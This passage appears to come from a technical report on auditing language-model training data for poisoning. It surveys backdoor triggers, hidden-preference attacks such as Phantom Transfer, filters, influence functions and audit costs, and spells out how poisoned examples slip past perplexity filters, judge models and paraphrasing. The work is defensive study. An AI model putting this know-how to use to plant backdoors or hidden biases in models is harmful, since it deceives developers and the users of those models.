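Relabeling does not help against a clean-label attack because the original labels are already correct. More detailed annotation might help. Volkov and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around every immediately noticeable object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If an attacker had pasted hats onto cats, as Khaddaj and colleagues did, an auditor could count the boxes and find that hats were unusually common in pictures of cats. Annotators would not draw a box around a faint pattern or a few changed pixels in a corner.

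## Experiments on text used to train language models

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses text without separate labels, so an auditor has to look for something odd in the text itself. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant or adapts it to a task, usually gives the auditor more to check because each example pairs a prompt with a response.

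### What an auditor can measure in text

An auditor of plain text can look for duplicates, rare strings and surprising passages, or ask another language model to judge each document. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. A language model goes through the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each next token $t_i$. For a document of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

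A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Suppose ordinary web text has a perplexity of 10, and random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 have a perplexity of 200,000. Replacing some of the tokens in a 1,000-token document with random ones then has this effect:

| Random tokens | Perplexity of the whole document |
|---|---|
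| None | 10 |
| 3 (one made-up word) | 10.3 |
| 100 | 27 |
| 850 | about 45,000 |

Removing documents with high perplexity would filter out pages of gibberish but miss a single strange word in otherwise ordinary text. Scoring short passages separately would make that word stand out, but it would also flag serial numbers and unusual surnames. Fluent false statements may also have lower perplexity than clumsy true ones.

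Removing duplicates stops an attacker who posts the same text hundreds of times, but not one who rewords it. Counting rare strings can reveal a made-up trigger, but not a common word used as one. A judge model can recognise harmful content or a wrong answer, but it needs criteria for what counts as suspicious.

In fine-tuning data, the response serves as the label, so the auditor can validate it by checking whether it answers the prompt correctly and harmlessly. An attack that changes only the responses is a label-only attack. If every response is a good answer by human standards, the attack is a clean-label one, and this check will miss it.

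### How many poisoned documents a model needs

The 250 altered documents in the running example come from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each run with three random seeds. Including extra runs on half and double the usual amount of text, they trained 72 models.

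They tested a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. To measure it, they compared the perplexity of what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

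| Parameters | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. "Near-constant" is a fair description, but the number needed may still grow with size. It lies between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could have roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing any result in the table. The backdoor did become effective at similar stages of training in all four sizes, which counts against such growth. The running example has a trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as the largest run.

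Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

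Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Teaching a model more complex behaviour might take more than 250 documents.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays fixed, an auditor who reads documents at random has to read more as the collection grows. But these documents would be easy to filter out. Each had a short piece of ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so a perplexity limit should remove nearly all of them. The fine-tuning examples contained openly harmful answers, which a judge model would probably flag even if it did not identify the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test filters, so their results show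 how few documents are enough once they reach the training run, but not how many would get past a filter.

Halder and colleagues' September 2026 theory concerns a different effect of poisoning, the damage to ordinary performance. They trained language models on data with larger poisoned shares, without targeting a backdoor, and measured how much higher their perplexity on clean text was than a matching clean model's. The proportional increase was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. Both $C$ and $a$ were higher in larger models, and both changed during training. The researchers did not measure attack success, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the near-constant number.

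The two findings can both be true. If an attacker always uses 250 documents, the poisoned share falls as the collection grows, and the damage to ordinary performance falls with it for a given $C$ and $a$. With an exponent of 1/2, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would reduce the damage almost fivefold, although the backdoor worked equally well at both sizes. Larger models have a higher $C$, which could offset some of this reduction. Even so, a developer who monitors only ordinary performance may get less warning as collections grow.

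### A planted word that filters found

Filters work well when altered examples share something that ordinary ones lack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested their filters on several known attacks before testing them on their own attack. In one dataset, every example with the backdoor contained the made-up word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter compared each word's frequency in the suspect data and a reference dataset, then flagged examples with unexpectedly common words. It caught every altered example and flagged no ordinary ones. A judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, also caught every altered example but flagged 6% of the others, because some contained harmful content without the trigger.

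The word filter relied entirely on the odd word. On another dataset, "Israeli dishes", it caught nothing, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. A judge with a full description of the attack flagged every altered example and no others. GPT-5 also removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one on two datasets whose answers carried a hidden code, when its instructions included the codebook. Real auditors seldom have a description of the attack, and they are even less likely to have a codebook.

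### Filters on examples that look ordinary

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) considers a developer who fine-tunes a model on examples that users submit. One user wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed, so they submit altered examples that each pair a request for a question on some topic with an ordinary question. These examples had no strange words or harmful content. With 50 of them in the data, the share of other people's questions that could be recovered almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

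To test filters, the researchers mixed 100 altered examples with 5,040 benign ones about mathematics. They used three detectors of unusual text, called CVDD, DATE and SIK, and set each to flag the most unusual 2%. Each detector worked on the instructions alone, the responses alone, or both together. A judge model also assessed whether each pair was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. The researchers summarised precision and recall in a single number, F1, which is high only if both are high:

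$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Method | Text checked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| Judge model | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Five other combinations | | 0% | 0% | 0 |

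Altered examples made up about 2% of the data, so flagging examples at random would have had a precision of about 2%. Only CVDD clearly did better. It probably achieved its best result because the altered responses were questions, whereas ordinary responses were solutions. The judge had little basis for flagging the altered examples, since the request was for a question and the response was a suitable one.

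DATE's 40% recall looks odd beside its precision, but both figures would fit if DATE flagged about 100 examples, two of them correctly, and only five distinct altered instructions remained after the researchers removed duplicates. If so, each instruction originally appeared about 20 times, and counting repeated instructions might have exposed the attack better than any of the detectors did, although the attacker could have reworded them. The experiment is good evidence that general-purpose filters miss such examples, but weaker evidence that a curious auditor would miss them.

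*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports similar results for computer code with a much larger poisoned share. It examines poisoning as a way for code owners to deter people from training on their code without permission. The owner adds fragments that run without affecting what the program does. After a tenth of the functions in a large public project were altered, the project still passed all 57,764 of its own tests, so running the code would not have revealed the change.

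The researchers altered 10% of a set of 100,000 Java functions and fine-tuned a small coding model on the set. The model solved 31% of test problems before fine-tuning, 38% after fine-tuning on clean code and 20% after fine-tuning on the altered set. The best two filters had recalls of 41% and 54%, but they left 7.9% and 8.2% of the remaining code altered. Those shares imply that the filters also discarded a great deal of ordinary code. Applied to 1,000 functions, the figures work out as follows:

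| Filter | Altered functions removed, of 100 | Ordinary functions removed, of 900 | Altered share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode | 41 | about 212 | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54 | about 385 | 8.2% |

DeCoMa caught more altered functions, but they made up a slightly higher share of the data it kept because it also discarded over 40% of the ordinary code. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data still did worse than the original model.

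Xiao and colleagues also trained a detector on known examples, half of them altered. It flagged all the clean code, so it had learned nothing useful. This could be due to poor training as much as to well-hidden alterations, and the researchers do not claim that their alterations are undetectable.

### Estimating each example's effect on the model

An auditor can also train the model first and then estimate how much each example changed it. Thota and Nilizadeh applied this idea to models that summarise documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (June 2026). Their attacks were label-only, meaning they changed the summaries but not the documents. Some altered summaries reversed the document's sentiment or added toxic language, while others changed a fact or the description of a demographic group.

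The method uses influence functions. For a training pair $i$ and a trusted validation pair $t$, the influence is

$$I(i,t) = -\nabla_\theta L_t^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_i$ describes how the loss on the training pair changes with the model's parameters, which determines the direction in which training on that pair would move them. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_t$ describes how that move would affect the loss on the trusted pair. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for the parameters being easier to move in some directions than in others. Calculating $H$ exactly is impractical for large models, so the researchers used an approximation. They averaged each training pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents and kept the 20% of the training data with the largest absolute scores.

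They then checked this fifth for the four kinds of attack. One classifier compared the sentiment of the document and summary, and another detected toxic language. A third model scored whether the summary agreed with the facts in the document. The last check compared how many negative descriptions the summary attached to different groups. They flagged any example that failed at least one check.

The tests covered nine models and six datasets, with 5,000 to 30,000 training pairs. When 10% of the pairs were altered, the top-ranked fifth of pairs contained 71% to 86% of the altered ones, depending on the model and attack. Between 86% and 96% of the flags were correct.

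The paper also reports recalls of 84% to 94%, but these cannot refer to all the altered pairs. For BART-Large and reversed sentiment, for example, it reports a recall of 93%, but only 86% of the altered pairs were in the fifth that the researchers checked. If 93% is the recall within that fifth, the overall recall is about 80%. By the same calculation, the overall recall for Vicuna-13B and altered descriptions of groups is about 60%.

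An attacker who knows the method can choose less influential examples. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the altered pairs evenly over high, medium and low influence, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. If only the high-influence third had reached the content checks, recall over all altered pairs would have been about 25%.

The content checks also match the attacks the researchers planted, so an attack with a different aim might pass them. Rare poison would be even harder to find. If 10% of all pairs are altered and the top fifth of the ranking contains 80% of those, then 40% of the pairs in that fifth are altered. If the ranking worked equally well for 250 altered documents among a million, the top fifth would contain 200 of them and 199,800 ordinary ones. It might not work that well, since influence functions did poorly even on images in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

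### Traits that survive filtering and paraphrasing

The number lists that pass on a preference for an animal are an example of what Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. According to Draganov and colleagues' summary of that work, the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model learned from data that GPT-4o had written, which fits the view that the effect requires the two models to share a base model.

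*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, describes an attack that works across model families. The researchers fine-tuned models on short answers to 52,000 everyday instructions. The answers came from a model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, but none mentioned the preference openly. The fine-tuned models often named the same target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country, while models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never did. Answers from Google's Gemma 3 passed the preference on to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

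The researchers gave a judge model all the information an auditor could want, including the target, how the attack worked, which model had written the answers and examples of openly biased answers. The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the altered answers. Without this information, it flagged 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset, so its flags are weak evidence of an attack.

In another defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models named the exact target when asked 50 questions. The comparison is removing a random 10% of the data.

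| Fine-tuned model and target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
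| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

With only 50 questions, a score can easily move by ten points or more by chance. The researchers call the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered seven of the eight scores, four of them by half or more. It did not reliably remove the preference, and the eighth score rose.

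In the "BadMagick" data, a single word identified each altered example. Here the preference probably lies in slight choices of wording and framing across thousands of answers, each unremarkable on its own. That would explain why paraphrasing, which keeps some of the framing, weakens the effect but does not eliminate it. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind but have not identified the features responsible.

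The experiment favoured the attack in several ways. Before the test, the researchers had used the same judge model to discard answers in which it detected the preference, so it was bound to flag few of those that remained. A careful attacker could do the same, but a different judge might detect other signs. The researchers did not formally test human readers.

The main datasets also consisted entirely of altered examples. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all failed to stop the attack, but they look for a minority that differs from an ordinary majority, and these datasets had no ordinary majority. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three.

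The share of altered data mattered more than the amount, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. A dataset with 2,000 altered and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 altered and 6,000 clean. An attacker with 250 documents in a huge collection would therefore probably achieve nothing this way. The danger is greater for a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier, and mixing in data from other sources should reduce it. The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

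### Testing the trained model instead

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should also examine the trained model, because a preference that no single example reveals may be obvious in the model's answers. They asked the model simple questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used GPT-5 to check the replies for anything odd. GPT-5 flagged something in 100% of evaluations of models with the Reagan preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model, so a single positive result would be weak evidence. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, gave the altered and clean models similar scores.

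These tests are much less useful when the model's bias depends on a trigger. Another version of the attack altered half of 50,000 examples, and the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions exposed this model far less often. The researchers therefore recommend combining model tests with records of the data's origin and checks on whole datasets. They also suggest looking inside the model, for instance by comparing its activity before and after fine-tuning.

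Thota and Nilizadeh had more success with a test designed for summarization. They made small, meaning-preserving changes to the opening sentences of a document and measured how much more often the summary then left those sentences out. Clean models averaged a score of 3.0. Models trained on data that was 10% to 50% poisoned scored between 8.2 and 10.9, and a cut-off of 7.5 separated the two groups completely. These attacks had no trigger either, so the result does not extend to backdoors.

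### Language-model agents as dataset auditors

A language model with access to the web can investigate a dataset by looking up who published it and comparing it with other sources. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) tested whether such agents notice fabricated data. The study concerned data that agents download and analyse, not data used to train them, but the task is close to that of a developer who finds a dataset in a public repository and has to decide whether to train on it.

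The researchers altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They put the datasets in private repositories that looked public to the three agents they tested, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They then asked the agents general research questions that did not mention any dataset. Each subject had three prompt wordings and two opposite false conclusions, and each agent ran five times on every combination, for a total of 450 runs.

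The agents retrieved the fabricated dataset in 84.22% of runs but flagged the manipulation in only 27 runs (6.0%). In 49.56% of runs, they presented the false conclusion without any caveat. Gemini CLI did so most often (62.0%) and Codex least often (31.3%). Asking for a more critical analysis reduced false conclusions but did not help the agents detect manipulation. The request seems to have changed which datasets they chose. Some agents criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the altered one.

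A second set of 450 runs compared two remedies with a baseline, with 150 runs per condition. The first remedy was to describe the agent in its instructions as an honest and statistically rigorous scientist. This raised detection to 30.67%, but 16.67% of runs still ended with an unqualified false conclusion. The second added a structured provenance check, in which the agent searched for papers that cited the dataset, looked at signs of use such as downloads, tested for statistical anomalies, compared the data with related datasets and considered whether someone might have poisoned it.

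With the provenance check, agents flagged the manipulation in 77.33% of 150 runs, but they still used the fabricated data in 40% of runs. No run ended with an unqualified false conclusion, though this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% even if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because they all used the same ten altered datasets.

The best predictors of a high-risk rating were disagreement with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values. A careful forger could avoid the anomalies, but would find it harder to support a false conclusion while staying consistent with independent data. Citations and downloads are less reliable signs. Download counts are easy to inflate, as Gyevnár and colleagues point out, and a new but genuine dataset may have no citations or downloads. An auditor would therefore also need to know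 how often the full check flags honest datasets.

Developers could use such a check on a fine-tuning dataset that has a named publisher, a description and comparable datasets. It would work less well on a web crawl, because most pages have no description and many make claims that no other dataset covers. It would probably also have missed the answers in *Phantom Transfer*, which contained no impossible values and did not need to contradict any other source.

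## What the checks cost at web scale

A language-model agent can spend several minutes investigating one dataset, but a check that takes one second per document would take 32 years of machine time for a billion documents. Developers spread such work over many graphics processors and usually measure it in processor-hours (one processor running for an hour). The estimates here assume that each processor performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations per second. This is realistic for training, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports between 3.8 and $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ on Nvidia's GH200 processors.

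### How the cost of each check grows

The time needed to compute a cryptographic hash depends on the number of bytes. A trillion tokens of English text take up about four terabytes. An ordinary processor core can compute SHA-256 at roughly a gigabyte per second, so it could hash the whole collection in about an hour. The hashes would take up 32 gigabytes. Hashing the several hundred terabytes of images behind LAION-5B would take one core several days, though downloading them again would probably take longer.

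MinHash costs more because each document needs many hash values. Comparing the resulting sketches would be harder still if the auditor had to compare all $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of documents. A shortcut called banding avoids this. The auditor divides each sketch into $b$ bands of $r$ values and compares only documents that agree on every value in at least one band. For two documents with Jaccard similarity $J$, the probability of this is

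$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 bands of eight values to remove near-duplicates from a large web collection. With those settings, two documents share a band almost always if they are 90% similar, 77% of the time if they are 75% similar, 5% of the time if they are 50% similar, and almost never if they are unrelated. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) used banding to remove near-duplicates from 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 older V100 processors, or about 80 processor-hours per trillion tokens.

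For an encoder or a judge model, the cost depends on the tokens multiplied by the model's parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so for $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

$$\text{processor-hours} = \frac{2PD}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600}$$

By this estimate, an encoder with 100 million parameters needs about 140 processor-hours, and a judge with 8 billion needs about 11,000. Storing a billion embeddings takes 1.5 terabytes if each has 768 two-byte numbers.

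The compute needed for nearest-neighbour search grows with the number of pairs compared. Comparing every embedding with every other in the whole collection takes about $2 \times 768 \times (10^9)^2$ operations, or 1,100 processor-hours. On the million-document subset, most checks need a thousandth of the compute they need on the whole collection, but this one needs a millionth because there are a million times fewer pairs. Searching the whole collection for the subset's neighbours would take about one processor-hour.

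Influence estimates need each example's gradient, which takes about six operations per parameter and token to calculate, according to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). Training takes the same number, so calculating a 70-billion-parameter model's gradients for every document takes about as much compute as training the model once.

| Check | What drives the cost | One billion documents | One million documents |
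|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Bytes | 1 core-hour | 4 seconds |
| MinHash | Text length, hash functions and candidate pairs | 80 processor-hours | 5 minutes |
| Embedding with a 100-million-parameter encoder | Tokens × parameters | 140 processor-hours | 8 minutes |
| Exact nearest-neighbour search | Pairs × embedding length | 1,100 processor-hours | 4 seconds |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | Tokens × parameters | 11,000 processor-hours | 11 processor-hours |
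| Gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens × parameters | 290,000 processor-hours | 290 processor-hours |
| Human review of false flags, at a rate of 0.1% | Flags × minutes per flag | 16,700 person-hours | 17 person-hours |
| Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens × parameters | 290,000 processor-hours | 290,000 processor-hours |

Retraining costs the same in both columns because the developer still trains on the whole collection after removing documents from the subset.

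*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists a price of 14.21 dollars per hour for an Nvidia B200. At that rate, embedding the collection would cost about 2,000 dollars, running the 8-billion-parameter judge about 160,000 and computing the gradients about 4.1 million. These are probably overestimates because a B200 is faster than the processor assumed here. A commercial judge would cost more than the 8-billion-parameter one. The same paper lists GPT-6-sol at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, so processing the collection would cost 2 million dollars and verdicts of 50 tokens each would add half a million. Judging only the subset would cost about 2,500 dollars.

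Human review can easily cost more than the computing. Reviewing one million false flags at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that costs $500,000, about three times the cost of running the smaller judge on everything. One minute is optimistic, since most people need about three minutes to read a 1,000-token document in full.

The cost of an audit does not depend on the size of the model that the developer goes on to train. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this point about annotating its pretraining text, which took about three days on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. If the auditing model has $P_a$ parameters and the trained model has $P_m$, the audit adds this share to the cost of training:

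$$\frac{2P_aD}{6P_mD} = \frac{P_a}{3P_m}$$

For a 70-billion-parameter model, the encoder adds 0.05% to training compute and the 8-billion-parameter judge adds 3.8%. For a model the same size as the judge, the judge would add a third, so a thorough audit takes a much larger share of a small developer's compute.

### Estimates compared with reported times

Formulas based on operation counts predict training time well but tend to underestimate the time needed to label or filter text. Three projects that labelled or filtered web text for other purposes have reported their costs.

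To pick out educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter language model score 460,000 pages, then used the scores to train a small classifier on top of an existing encoder with about 110 million parameters. Applying the classifier to 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours and produced FineWeb-Edu. That is 400 H100-hours per trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimate for an encoder of that size.

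*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a larger effort, in which a model with half a billion parameters gave each of 23.6 billion documents 12 kinds of label, including subject, page type and technical correctness. The labeling took about 90,000 processor-hours on AMD's MI300X chips.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training text to keep a model from learning biology that might help somebody build a weapon. They first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. A classifier called ModernBERT then examined the documents that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

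The table compares the reported times with estimates from the formulas. The estimate for O'Brien and colleagues uses their own count of operations. The last two rows are the training runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

| Task | Estimated processor-hours | Reported processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 15 trillion tokens for FineWeb-Edu | 2,300 | 6,000 |
| Labelling 24 trillion tokens for Essential-Web | 16,700 | 90,000 |
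| Filtering 550 billion tokens for *Deep Ignorance* | 50 | 2,900 |
| Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | 710 | 790 |
| Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | 6,300 | 6,300 |

Small models often leave a large processor partly idle, and loading text takes time that the formula leaves out. The gap for *Deep Ignorance* is especially wide, possibly because the reported time includes the search for technical terms, which does not use the graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering added 0.83% to the computation used for training, which is correct as a count of operations. If their training ran at the speed assumed here, it took about 22,000 processor-hours, and filtering added about 13% to that time.

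Longer answers also take longer to produce, because a model generates them one token at a time. Essential AI measured how many documents per second different models could label on one processor. Its documents average about 1,000 tokens, as in the running example, so the speeds apply directly to that example.

| Model | Form of answer | Documents per second | Processor-hours for one billion documents |
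|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Full | 0.54 | 514,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Full | 1.40 | 198,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Condensed, without instructions | 6.30 | 44,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Condensed, without instructions | 70.28 | 4,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Classification only | 189.23 | 1,500 |

The formula gives 44,000 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, which matches the row with condensed answers. Full answers averaged 791 tokens and took 4.5 times as long. The 8-billion-parameter judge should therefore take about 50,000 hours, rather than 11,000, if it writes a reason for every verdict. Asking for reasons only when the judge flags a document would avoid most of the extra time.

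The half-billion-parameter model learned its task from the 32-billion-parameter one, and its labels agreed with those of two stronger models almost as well on average (0.71 against 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But its agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27 for recognising text damaged during extraction from a web page. Auditors care about such oddities, so a good average score is weak evidence that a small model can replace a large one in an audit.

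Reported compute figures can also leave out the work of building a filter. The 32-billion-parameter model labelled about 104.6 million pages, some of which were used to train the small one. At the speed in the table, that takes about 21,000 processor-hours on top of the 90,000, although Essential AI found that far fewer labels would have been enough. O'Brien and colleagues did count this work, which made up about 70% of their 0.83%. Running the filter made up the remaining 0.25% or so. A developer can build one filter and use it to audit many collections, but may have to rebuild it when attackers change their methods.

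Huang and colleagues report the most impressive speed for a check designed to find poisoning. Their search for isolated images took 15 minutes on four A100 processors for 2.3 million image-and-caption pairs, while two other detectors took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. Because the search compares images only within random batches, its running time grows in proportion to the data, and a billion pairs would take about 430 processor-hours at the same rate. But training the model that supplies the embeddings took about 100 A100-hours, and retraining after removing the flagged pairs took about as long again. The whole process therefore took around 200 A100-hours, of which the search accounted for one.

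### Influence estimates and confirmation by retraining

Computing the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model for the subset is feasible at 290 processor-hours, but storing them is a problem. Each gradient has one number per parameter and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a million of them would fill 140 petabytes. Auditors therefore compress each gradient, often by multiplying it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of $k$ numbers. Doing this directly for documents of $T$ tokens increases the computation by a fraction of about $k/(3T)$, according to the formula in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. With 1,000-token documents and 3,000 numbers, compression would double the computation.

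*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to store gradients in less space. For one layer of the small model GPT-2, a compressed gradient can be a table of 768 rows and 192 columns, or 147,456 numbers. Such tables tend to have a simple structure, so the method approximates each one as the product of a column of 768 numbers and a row of 192, and stores only those 960 numbers. Overall, it used between 2.3 and 20 times less storage than an earlier method for estimates of similar quality. It also cut the time to answer 1,000 queries about 233,000 training examples from 211 seconds to 7, because the earlier method spent 96% of its time loading gradients.

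Li and colleagues also applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. An audit of the million-document subset is therefore technically feasible, though they tested how well the method traces a model's outputs to training examples, not how well it finds poison. *STRIDE* (2026) presents a faster method that took 9.9 hours for a 1.38-billion-parameter model trained on 18.2 billion tokens, while two other methods were too slow to finish at that size. But speed doesn't guarantee useful results. In the same study, a simpler method's scores had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the effects of actually changing the training data.

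Gradient methods do most of their computation once, before any queries. In *Concept-TRAK* (2025), calculating gradients for 100,000 LAION images took 16 to 32 H100-hours, depending on the method, and each later query took one to three minutes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that the compute needed for every gradient method it tested grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents. By that rule, a million images would take 160 to 320 H100-hours, close to the estimate for the text subset. The auditor has to calculate new gradients for each new model but can reuse embeddings from a frozen encoder.

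Confirming that a removal helped can take much more computation than finding what to remove. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to find the sentences from which small language models learned particular points of grammar. The scoring took 190 hours on L40S processors. To check the results, the researchers trained 275 models, most of them after removing selected or random sentences. This training took about 5,700 hours on the faster H100. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100-hours to train more than 70 models and compare ways of preparing their data, more than 13 times what they used to score FineWeb.

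Developers usually make such comparisons with small models. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports 240 H100-hours for a test run with a 1-billion-parameter model and 3,700 or 7,300 with a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the amount of training text. Developers can use these runs to check whether a filter has damaged ordinary performance, but they need the trigger to check whether it removed a backdoor.

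An auditor who has found a suspicious group of documents with a visible trigger could test the documents with fairly little compute. The 600-million-parameter model in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor would take about 30 processor-hours to train. The auditor could train one such model with the suspicious documents and one without them, then try the trigger on both. A difference in how the models respond would be good evidence that the documents plant a backdoor. Even if the models respond the same way, the documents might still affect a larger model, particularly if the hidden behaviour is too complex for a small one to learn.

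### What a subset does not save

Running the judge on a million documents takes 11 processor-hours, but choosing those documents may take more. Selecting them by web address, change of domain owner or date needs little computing. Selecting by subject or by how unusual the text looks requires some check of every document. With the encoder, that check takes 140 processor-hours, bringing the audit to 151. This is still 73 times less computing than running the judge on everything, but selecting by address, owner or date would make the saving about a thousandfold.

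The results of such a pass can be reused. For example, an auditor can select mathematics pages with a simple query on the Essential-Web labels. In a test on about 100 million pages, selecting by subject label found 97.6% of the pages from known mathematics sites while keeping only 0.5% of the collection. Embeddings can also be reused for several searches. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) reports that, once the embeddings existed, each new selection from about 15,000 medical scans took less than an hour on an ordinary processor.

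Each new crawl needs a new audit. FineWeb combines 96 crawls, and an attacker could have altered pages before any of them. The auditor can use hashes to skip exact copies of pages that have already passed, and MinHash to find near-copies. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, starting with the newest, they removed as much as 90% of the data in the oldest crawls. But an auditor shouldn't skip every near-copy, because a page with one planted comment is a near-copy of the original. Comparing the two versions and checking only the new text would be safer.

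The remaining pages may also be harder to audit. In one 2013 crawl, Penedo and colleagues found that the 10% they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Such pages would probably raise more false flags than average, so removing 90% of the pages might save much less than 90% of the reviewers' time.

Deleting flagged documents without review saves time but loses good data. O'Brien and colleagues compared deleting every document that contained at least two of their technical terms with deleting only those that a classifier also rejected. The term search had a recall of 98%, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, even in test sets with many relevant documents. The average score on general tests was 55.5% for the model trained on text filtered by the term search alone, 57.4% for the one that also used the classifier,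 and 56.1% for the one trained on unfiltered text. These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. Penedo and colleagues found that the rule that most improved one test score also removed about 30% of all tokens, so they replaced it with milder rules.

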